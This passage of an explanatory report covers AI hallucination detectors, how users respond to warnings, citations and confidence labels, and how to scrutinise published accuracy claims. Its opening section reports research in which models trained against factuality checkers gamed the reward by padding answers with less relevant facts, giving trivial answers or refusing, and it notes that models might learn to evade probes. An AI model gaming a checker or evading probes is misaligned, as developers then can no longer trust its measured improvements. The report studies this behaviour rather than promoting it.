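Developers can also use a detector's score as a reward in training. This can reduce hallucinations, but it can also teach the model to score well in unhelpful ways.

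*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with an automatic checker that searches the web for evidence on each claim. Rewarding only the share of supported claims raised that share from 45.0% to 69.7%. But a separate judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, because some of the added facts were less relevant. When training also rewarded the number of supported claims, the share reached 74.5% and the preference rate fell to 36.9%.

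When asked in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance raised the preference rate to 54.4% and kept the supported share at 68.1%. People did not check these results, and the final test used a version of the checker used in training, so some of the gain could come from the model learning the checker's quirks.

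*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) found a similar shortcut when it trained a model to write hallucinations that were hard to detect. The model learned to give trivial answers or refuse, and the researchers had to penalize this.

Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent such shortcuts by running their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not change the signals the probes used. The trained model made about as many claims as before, and the reward probes still worked when applied to it. The probe that flagged hallucinations also still worked, with a precision of 0.85, but its score was not part of the reward. The researchers caution that longer training might still lead a model to evade the probes.

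Training can make a detector less useful even if the model never learns to deceive it. In the 1,000-answer example, suppose training removed the 41 errors the judge could catch and left the other nine. The assistant would make far fewer errors, but the judge's recall on the remaining ones would be zero, and every flag would be a false alarm. Developers should therefore keep a separate detector and a set of human-labelled answers out of training, and use them to measure whether the model has improved.

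## What users do with warnings, citations and stated confidence

Warnings, citations and stated confidence help only if users respond by accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, which is called appropriate reliance. The two measures of how far users fall short are overreliance, the share of wrong answers they accept, and underreliance, the share of right answers they reject.

A warning can lead users to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more right ones. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and the company that runs it puts "This answer may contain mistakes" under every one. Users can't tell from the warning which 20 answers are wrong, so if it makes them more cautious, they may also reject some of the 80 right ones.

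| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Overreliance | 80% | 60% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 25% |
| Correct decisions | 76 + 4 = 80 | 60 + 8 = 68 |

With the warning, people trust the answers less, accepting 72 instead of 92. They also make fewer correct decisions, because they reject 16 more right answers and only 4 more wrong ones. The warning would still be worth having if accepting a wrong answer did more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

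The effect of a warning also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If only 50 of the 100 answers were right and the warning changed people's behaviour at the same rates, it would not change the number of correct decisions. If all 100 were wrong, the warning would double that number from 20 to 40. Experiments on warnings usually include far more wrong answers than a good assistant gives, so they can make a warning look more useful than it would be in practice.

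### Length and conversational tone

People are not good at telling right answers from wrong ones by reading them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 122 people in the United States each read 40 answers with the model's explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities and did not show to the participants. The table shows how well each separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

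| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful information about their own errors that was missing from their explanations. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic did little better than others. With GPT-3.5, their AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

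On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the full range of model confidence. As a result, the models got only 50–63% of them right, and someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would expect better. The choice of questions can't explain the low AUROC, though, because overrating every answer doesn't change which answers a person ranks highest.

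In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations of different lengths. Long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) made people more confident than short ones (about 24 to 34 words), and short ones made them more confident than the answer alone. The extra text did not help people find the errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

A friendly manner has a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a prompt and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the conversational version more credible, even when the claims were absurd, such as that ginger can be more effective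 than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Because every answer was false, the experiment doesn't show whether a conversational style would also make people more willing to accept correct medical advice.

### Hedges

An assistant can express uncertainty in words. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, explanations opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people were more confident in the answer when the phrase expressed more certainty. To simulate an assistant whose wording matches its internal confidence, the researchers then kept only the ratings for which the two happened to agree. In that subset, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

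However, people's answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Participants could recognise that an answer was doubtful, but they did not know enough to find a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

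Hedges worked better when people could check other sources. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them use any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge. One group's hedges were in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and the other's were impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...". The third group saw no hedges.

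People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. Impersonal hedges may still work, but the study was too small to show it.

Accuracy improved even though the researchers placed the hedges at random, which meant a hedge gave no clue that an answer was wrong. People must have become more suspicious of wrong answers than of right ones, because with yes-or-no questions and a system that is right half the time, equal suspicion of both would have left accuracy unchanged. The hedges probably prompted some people to look for other evidence, which would usually support a right answer and contradict a wrong one. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also traced the gain to less overreliance on wrong answers,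 although some overreliance remained.

### Confidence labels and percentages

Many designers prefer a separate label, which a detector can supply without changing the answer. In the largest test of such labels, *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had a label for high or low confidence, a more prominent bubble with the same information, or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others had source icons, source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, or no indicator.

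Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. The table covers those who saw some indication of confidence.

| | Average accuracy rating |
|---|---|
| High confidence shown | 3.77 |
| Low confidence shown | 3.62 |
| Answer was right | 3.77 |
| Answer was wrong | 3.62 |

The confidence indicator changed the ratings by only about 0.15 points, as much as the answer's correctness did. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times the correct one, yet people in the medical group still rated the answers they saw 3.6 on average. There was no sign that the indicators affected right and wrong answers differently, so a detector that labelled a wrong answer high-confidence would make the error slightly more convincing.

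These results reflect first impressions. Participants could not open a source or ask a follow-up question, and they had no decision to make. An indicator might have more effect on someone about to act on the answer, or less on someone who has seen the same label hundreds of times.

People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had checked the answer, so the user didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but participants in the experiment trusted answers with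 percentages slightly less than answers with labels.

A clearer label would state what the figure measures, for example "In our tests, answers with this rating were right 85% of the time." The company could make that claim only if the confidence were calibrated.

Errors also reduce trust quickly. When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points on a five-point scale after a right answer and fell by 1.42 points after a wrong one. Warren and colleagues suggest that indicators should err on the side of low confidence. But an assistant that understates its confidence will lead people to reject more right answers, so this is good advice only where errors do much more harm than unnecessary doubt.

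### Citations

Unlike confidence labels, citations can be checked by users, but most users seem to treat their presence as reassurance. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers added zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. They searched the web for relevant pages to cite after the model had answered, but gave some participants citations to pages found for other people's questions instead.

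Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Relevant citations increased trust more than random ones, so people noticed the difference to some extent. Five citations increased trust no more than one did.

People checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. That count includes people who only moved the mouse over a citation to see the web address, so it overstates how often people read the cited page. Still, 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. This fits Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, in which 947 said they verified some answers but not all, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did.

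Trust was lower in answers whose citations people had checked. Participants chose what to check, so this doesn't show that checking makes people more sceptical. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look at its citations. When people checked random citations, average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations (7.73), so seeing an irrelevant address may have removed the reassurance that a citation gives.

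*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence that sources can help, because the researchers randomly chose which answers had them. The 308 participants each answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw responses from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Adding three clickable sources made people less likely to accept its wrong answers and more likely to accept its right ones.

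The quality of the sources probably mattered a great deal. The researchers took them from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a participant who opened a source attached to a wrong answer could often find the right answer there. Citations in everyday use are often less reliable, so opening them may not reveal a mistake.

The paper also includes a smaller study in which people solved problems with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant first accepted its answer, then found the mistake by checking the sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases in which people checked sources, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

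In the main experiment, adding an explanation to a right answer without sources raised agreement from 67% to 78%. An explanation can also expose an error. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. A careful reader could reject that answer without opening a source. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations tend to make people more confident whether or not the answer is right.

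### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting marks the doubtful words instead of the whole answer. If an assistant gives the kettle shop's postage price as £4.59 instead of £4.95, a highlight on the price shows the customer what to look up. A warning on the whole answer could also make them doubt the correct 30-day limit.

Trials of highlighting have had mixed results, and Warren and colleagues summarise several of them. When Do and colleagues highlighted parts of an answer according to how factual they were, people found the answer easier to check and trusted it more than without highlighting. In another trial, highlighting the parts that the model was uncertain about reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. In a third, highlighting code that programmers were likely to need to edit helped them finish their tasks faster.

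These trials measured different things, which explains part of the disagreement. Higher trust is an improvement only if the answers are accurate. The programming result is stronger evidence of a practical benefit, because the participants had a task to complete and the highlights showed them where to work. Programmers can also usually test the code by running it, so a wrong highlight wastes a little time but need not lead to a wrong decision. A patient who sees a highlight on a correct drug dose can't check it that way, and might take a different dose or none.

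Accurate highlighting is also harder to achieve than accurate warnings on whole answers, as LettuceDetect showed. A company that tests perfect highlights placed by hand will therefore overestimate how much a detector's highlights would help users.

### What a missing warning implies

Warnings on some answers can also change how people judge the answers without them. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings, presumably because they assumed someone had checked those too. The researchers called this the implied truth effect.

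An AI flag could have the same effect, and to some extent it should. In the previous section's example, 1.3% of unflagged answers were wrong, compared with 5% of all answers, so a reader who knew this would be right to trust unflagged answers a little more. But people may trust them too much, or believe that the detector checked things it did not. For example, a faithfulness detector would have passed the kettle shop's outdated 60-day limit. A customer who took the lack of a flag as confirmation would trust that false claim more than if there had been no detector.

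The effect may differ in size between headlines and AI answers. News readers probably know that fact-checkers can examine only a small share of headlines. A detector can check every answer, so users have a better reason to take the absence of a warning as a sign that an answer is accurate.

To measure whether flagging some answers makes errors in the unflagged ones more believable, a tester needs one group that sees the flags and another that sees the same answers without them. The effect is present if the first group accepts more of the unflagged wrong answers than the second group does. Comparing flagged with unflagged answers within one group is not enough, because a gap could mean that people trust the flagged answers less, the unflagged ones more, or both. The experiment by Warren and colleagues could not detect the effect either, because each person saw only one answer.

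One precaution is to distinguish claims that passed a check from claims that were never checked. For example, the kettle shop's assistant could label its claims "matches our help page", "not found on our help page" or "not checked". The first label is more accurate than a green tick because it doesn't imply that the help page is right.

### When signals improve decisions

The experiments so far suggest that a signal works best when people can act on it by looking at other evidence.

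| Signal | Share of answers wrong | Evidence people could consult | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched wording (Steyvers and colleagues) | 45–50% | Only the model's explanation | Better estimates of the model's accuracy, but no more correct answers |
| Confidence indicators (Warren and colleagues) | About half | None | Small changes in ratings, similar for right and wrong answers |
| First-person hedges (Kim and colleagues) | 50% | Anything | More correct answers |
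| Sources (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) | 50% | Linked pages | Fewer wrong answers accepted |
| Verification button (Liao and Sundar) | 100% | A check of the evidence | Less trust among those who clicked |

The last row comes from the second part of Liao and Sundar's experiment, which compared four designs: a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, a button people had to click to check the answer before continuing, an optional version of that button, and no way to check. McVerry reports that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the choice used the check.

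That is far more than the 10% of cited answers that people checked in Ding and colleagues' experiment. The button was probably easier to notice than a small number after a sentence, and people had only one answer to check instead of ten. The rate would probably be lower among people who use an assistant every day. As with the citations, people who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, so the group that had to click gives better evidence of the check's effect.

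The pattern in the table is suggestive, but the studies also differ in their questions, participants and measures. A direct test would randomly vary both the warning and the access to evidence. The high error rates are another reason for caution, because the benefit of a hedge depends on how often the answers are wrong. Suppose a hedge makes people 20 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer and 5 points less likely to accept a right one. Hedging every answer then raises the share of correct decisions by 7.5 points if half the answers are wrong, but lowers it by 3.75 points if only 5% are wrong.

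Using a detector to hedge only doubtful answers can reduce the number of right answers that people reject. Assuming the same effects on behaviour, hedging all 1,000 answers in the previous section's example would stop people from accepting 10 wrong answers but make them reject about 48 right ones. Hedging only the 320 answers that the judge flagged would prevent about 8 wrong acceptances and cause about 14 wrong rejections.

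How people respond to a flag matters even more. The next table uses the same 1,000 answers, on the assumptions that people accept every unflagged answer and that anyone who checks an answer reaches the right conclusion.

| Response to the 320 flagged answers | Correct decisions | Answers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Accept them all | 950 | 0 |
| Reject them all | 712 | 0 |
| Check a tenth and accept the rest | 954 | 32 |
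| Check them all | 991 | 320 |

Users who treated a flag as a verdict would do much worse than users who ignored it. A flag should therefore tell people to check something and make the check as quick as possible. In Warren and colleagues' interviews, people said they might not check a source when in a hurry, and they preferred designs that quoted the relevant passage to ones that only gave a link. For the kettle answer, the flag could show the sentence "Return postage costs £4.95" beside the wrong price, so the customer would not have to search two long help pages.

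A company can test its flags by showing them to a random half of users and hiding them from the rest, using answers that people have already marked as right or wrong. If it adds wrong answers to get enough data, it should calculate overreliance (accepting wrong answers) and underreliance (rejecting right ones) separately, then weight them by the assistant's real error rate. Otherwise a flag that makes people suspicious of everything could pass the test and still lead to worse decisions in everyday use. The company should also record how often people open the evidence, and repeat the measurement after a few weeks, when the flags are no longer new.

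## Checking a published accuracy claim

Suppose a company advertises that its assistant "hallucinates in 1% of answers". The figure could come from a very reliable product or from an ordinary one that had an easy test. Seven questions help to tell which:

1. What counts as wrong: a claim that the sources don't support, or a claim that is false?
2. What is the 1% a share of: all questions, attempted answers or single claims?
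3. Who chose the questions, and do they resemble the ones users ask?
4. Who graded the answers, and how often do the graders make mistakes?
5. Which version did the company test, and with which settings?
6. How wide is the margin of error?
7. Who gains from the figure?

The order of these questions matters because, without answers to the first two, the figure has no definite meaning and there is little point in asking about its margin of error.

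### What counts as wrong, and out of which answers

LexisNexis, a legal publisher, advertised that its AI research tool provided "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at its main rival, Thomson Reuters, said that retrieval cut hallucinations in the company's Westlaw tool "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested these two tools and a third, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, on 202 legal questions. The paper counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. By that definition, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions.

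The LexisNexis claim could still be true if it meant only that every link leads to a real document, but an answer with a real citation can be false. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the LexisNexis tool named a real case that a different judge had decided. After the test, LexisNexis released a second version of the tool and said that the company was promising hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection.

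The choice of denominator changes how the tools rank. Magesh and colleagues classed an answer as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct answer without citing authority for it. The last column, calculated from their figures, leaves those answers out.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
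| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI have about the same hallucination rate across all questions, but among complete answers, Ask Practical Law AI's rate is more than twice as high.

Published rates for general-purpose models vary even more, because some tests supply a document and others do not. Vectara's leaderboard measures how often a model adds unsupported content when it summarises a document. In August 2025, Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B had the lowest rate, 0.6%. The Artificial Analysis test supplies no documents. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on that test (79%) but a hallucination rate of about 57%.

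If Fable also added unsupported content to 1% of its summaries, that figure and the 57% could both be right. Summarising only requires a model to restate a text it has just received, while the closed-book test requires it to answer hard questions from memory. The 57% is also a share of only the questions that Fable failed to answer correctly. The 1% would be more relevant to someone summarising contracts, and the closed-book results to someone asking questions without a search tool.

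Two tests of faithfulness can also disagree. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7% on Vectara's leaderboard, but it failed about 16% of the time on Google's own test of whether answers stick to a supplied document. Google's test covered a wider range of requests and also counted an answer as a failure if it did not properly address the request.

### Whose questions, and who graded the answers

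A company testing its own product can drop the questions it gets wrong, and a critic can keep only those questions. Magesh and colleagues guarded against this by publicly registering their questions before running the test. They aimed some of the 202 questions at known weaknesses, with 70 about recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions and 22 based on a false premise. The hallucination rates may therefore be higher than in routine legal work. These questions don't explain the high rates, though, because the tools were most accurate on the false premises and also had high hallucination rates on general research questions.

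The researchers graded every answer by hand. A fourth person, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 of the answers and gave the same grade on 85.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.77. That is good agreement for legal questions, and publishing it lets readers judge how much the grading could have affected the results.

Vectara graded the summaries on its leaderboard with its own detector, HHEM-2.1. If a detector raised no false alarms but caught only half of the hallucinated summaries, a measured rate of 0.6% would mean a true rate of 1.2%. The documents being summarized also became too easy for the best models. Vectara has since replaced them with a larger, harder set, so sellers should say when a rate they quote comes from the old leaderboard.

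The EBU and BBC study of AI assistants and news shows how much a result depends on what graders look for. Its best-known finding is that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, translated where necessary. The questions came from real audience searches, and the organisers did not pick them to provoke mistakes. Journalists at the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

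The journalists graded accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own slant. An answer counted toward the 45% if it had a significant issue on any of these. Significant accuracy issues, including misquotations, appeared in 20% of answers. The table's last column excludes misquotations, which the journalists graded separately.

| | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
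|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the most answers with significant issues, but the fewest with significant factual errors. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with significant issues would fall from 45% to 34%. A headline that AI gets the news wrong 45% of the time would be mistaken, because that figure also counts problems such as bad sourcing, though these can still mislead a reader about where a claim came from.

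The method has weaknesses. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users would add this request, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems. The organisers had to settle the questions well in advance, so the test probably included fewer fast-moving stories than people ask about. Assistants do badly on such stories, so their results may have been better than they would be in everyday use.

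The grading could also have been too harsh or too lenient. The journalists worked for the organisations whose material the assistants were using, and each graded only about ten answers on average. Project teams rechecked every issue that a journalist had marked as significant, which would have removed some false alarms but was less likely to find errors the journalists had missed.

### Which version and settings

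OpenAI changed the hallucination rates in its announcement of Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, within hours on launch day. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of the page. Astra's rate was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% in one from 5:20 that afternoon. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform.

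The correction may well have been justified, but it changed the comparison. The older model hallucinated about three times as often as Astra on the original figures and nearly five times as often on the corrected ones. Anyone quoting such a rate should record the date, the exact model and the settings, such as how long the model could reason and whether it could search.

Products also change after an outside test. Magesh and colleagues tested legal tools between March and May 2024, so their results cannot show how today's versions perform. The EBU study tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as the default by the time the results came out. The best way to deal with this is to repeat the test. The BBC had run an earlier round itself, and the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the BBC's part of the EBU study.

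When the EBU (2025) announced the study, it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's July report, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still gave the October 2025 figures. The 45% figure therefore describes assistants from mid-2025, and several have since had major updates.

### How wide the margin is, and who gains

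If the advertised 1% came from two errors in 200 answers, the 95% interval would run from about 0.3% to 3.6%. The interval is about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI's 17%, and about 27% to 40% for Westlaw's 33%. The two tools' intervals do not overlap, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions.

The EBU's 45% is based on 2,709 answers to only 30 questions, some much harder than others, so the answers aren't independent. If they were, the margin of error would be about two points either way. With even a 0.05 correlation between answers to the same question, it would be more than four points.

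Verifying a very low error rate takes a very large test. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold software to summarise patients' conditions for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also claimed a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number.

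To support such a claim with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300,000 outputs with no severe errors. Checking them at three minutes each would take one person more than seven years of full-time work. An automatic checker would be faster, but if it caught only half of the severe errors, the test would need 600,000 outputs.

The unit of the rate also matters. If the rate was per sentence and each summary had 20 sentences, up to one summary in 5,000 could contain a severe error. A hospital that produced 500 summaries a day could then expect one such summary about every ten days.

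Pieces had an obvious interest in a low figure, but critics have interests too. The EBU's members compete with AI assistants for readers, and the EBU is pressing regulators to act, so a headline figure of 45% serves it better than one of 20%. Vectara's own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, came fifth on the August 2025 leaderboard, which Vectara graded with its own detector. These interests don't make the figures false, but they are a reason to look closely at how each publisher chose its definitions, questions and grading, and to prefer tests that outsiders can repeat.

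Sellers can make such tests difficult. Thomson Reuters refused Magesh and colleagues access to its Westlaw tool three times and granted it only after they published their first results.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must declare that level and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. The article does not set a minimum score or define a hallucination, so a buyer would still need to ask most of the seven questions.

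It also covers only high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A general chatbot is not usually high-risk. A legal research tool for judges would be, but one for law firms probably would not.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies technical standards to work from before the rules apply.

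In the United States, regulators can act against misleading accuracy claims under ordinary consumer-protection law. For example, in September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces after an investigation found its accuracy figures "likely inaccurate". At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending patient data to the company.

Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a law firm's summary of the settlement, sets out the main terms, which last five years:

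- Pieces must clearly disclose what its accuracy measures mean, or have an outside auditor substantiate them.
- It must not make unsubstantiated claims about its products' accuracy or how it tests and monitors them.
- It must tell customers about known risks and limitations, and about misuses that make errors more likely.
- It must give customers the documentation they need to understand the outputs and watch for patterns of inaccuracy.

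The settlement does not prove that the advertised rate was false. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, and Healthcare Dive reports that the company stood by its error rate. The terms bind only Pieces, but Kelley Drye suggests they indicate what state regulators may expect of other AI companies. Buyers could ask for the same information before signing a contract.

### What 95% accuracy means for a single answer

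If a claim passes all these checks and an assistant is right 95% of the time on the kinds of questions its users ask, a user who knows nothing else about an answer can reasonably treat it as having a 95% chance of being right. This does not mean that 95% of the answer's content is right or that the assistant is 95% confident in it. The question could be one that the assistant would get wrong every time.

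Most users know more than the published accuracy figure, since they at least know the subject of their question. Suppose 90% of questions are easy and the assistant gets 99% of those right, but only 59% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59%, or 95%. The risk of a wrong answer is 1% for an easy question and 41% for a hard one.

The EBU found large differences between questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Neither figure is close to the average for all questions, so a user who asked about tariffs would have been wrong to rely on that average.

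Whether an answer is flagged also changes the estimated chance that it is right. In the earlier example of an assistant that was wrong 5% of the time, that chance was about 87% for flagged answers and almost 99% for unflagged ones.

It seems best to use the accuracy figure for the narrowest group of questions that includes the user's own, but narrow groups contain few test questions. Suppose an assistant got 1,900 of 2,000 questions right, including 32 of 40 about pension tax. The overall figure is 95%, give or take one point. The pension figure is 80%, with an interval from about 65% to 90%. The pension figure is much less precise, but someone asking about pension tax should still use it, because even the top of its interval is below 95%. If the test had only five pension questions, the choice would be harder, and the user would do better to check the answer than to estimate how likely it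 is to be right.

The risk of getting a wrong answer also grows with repeated use. If errors are independent, someone who relies on 20 answers from a 95%-accurate assistant has a 36% chance that all of them are right. If errors cluster in certain subjects, more users will get 20 right answers, but the others will get several wrong ones, often on the subject they most need help with.

An accuracy rate also doesn't measure how much harm an error would do, so a drug dose is worth checking with a pharmacist even if the assistant's average accuracy is well above 95%.
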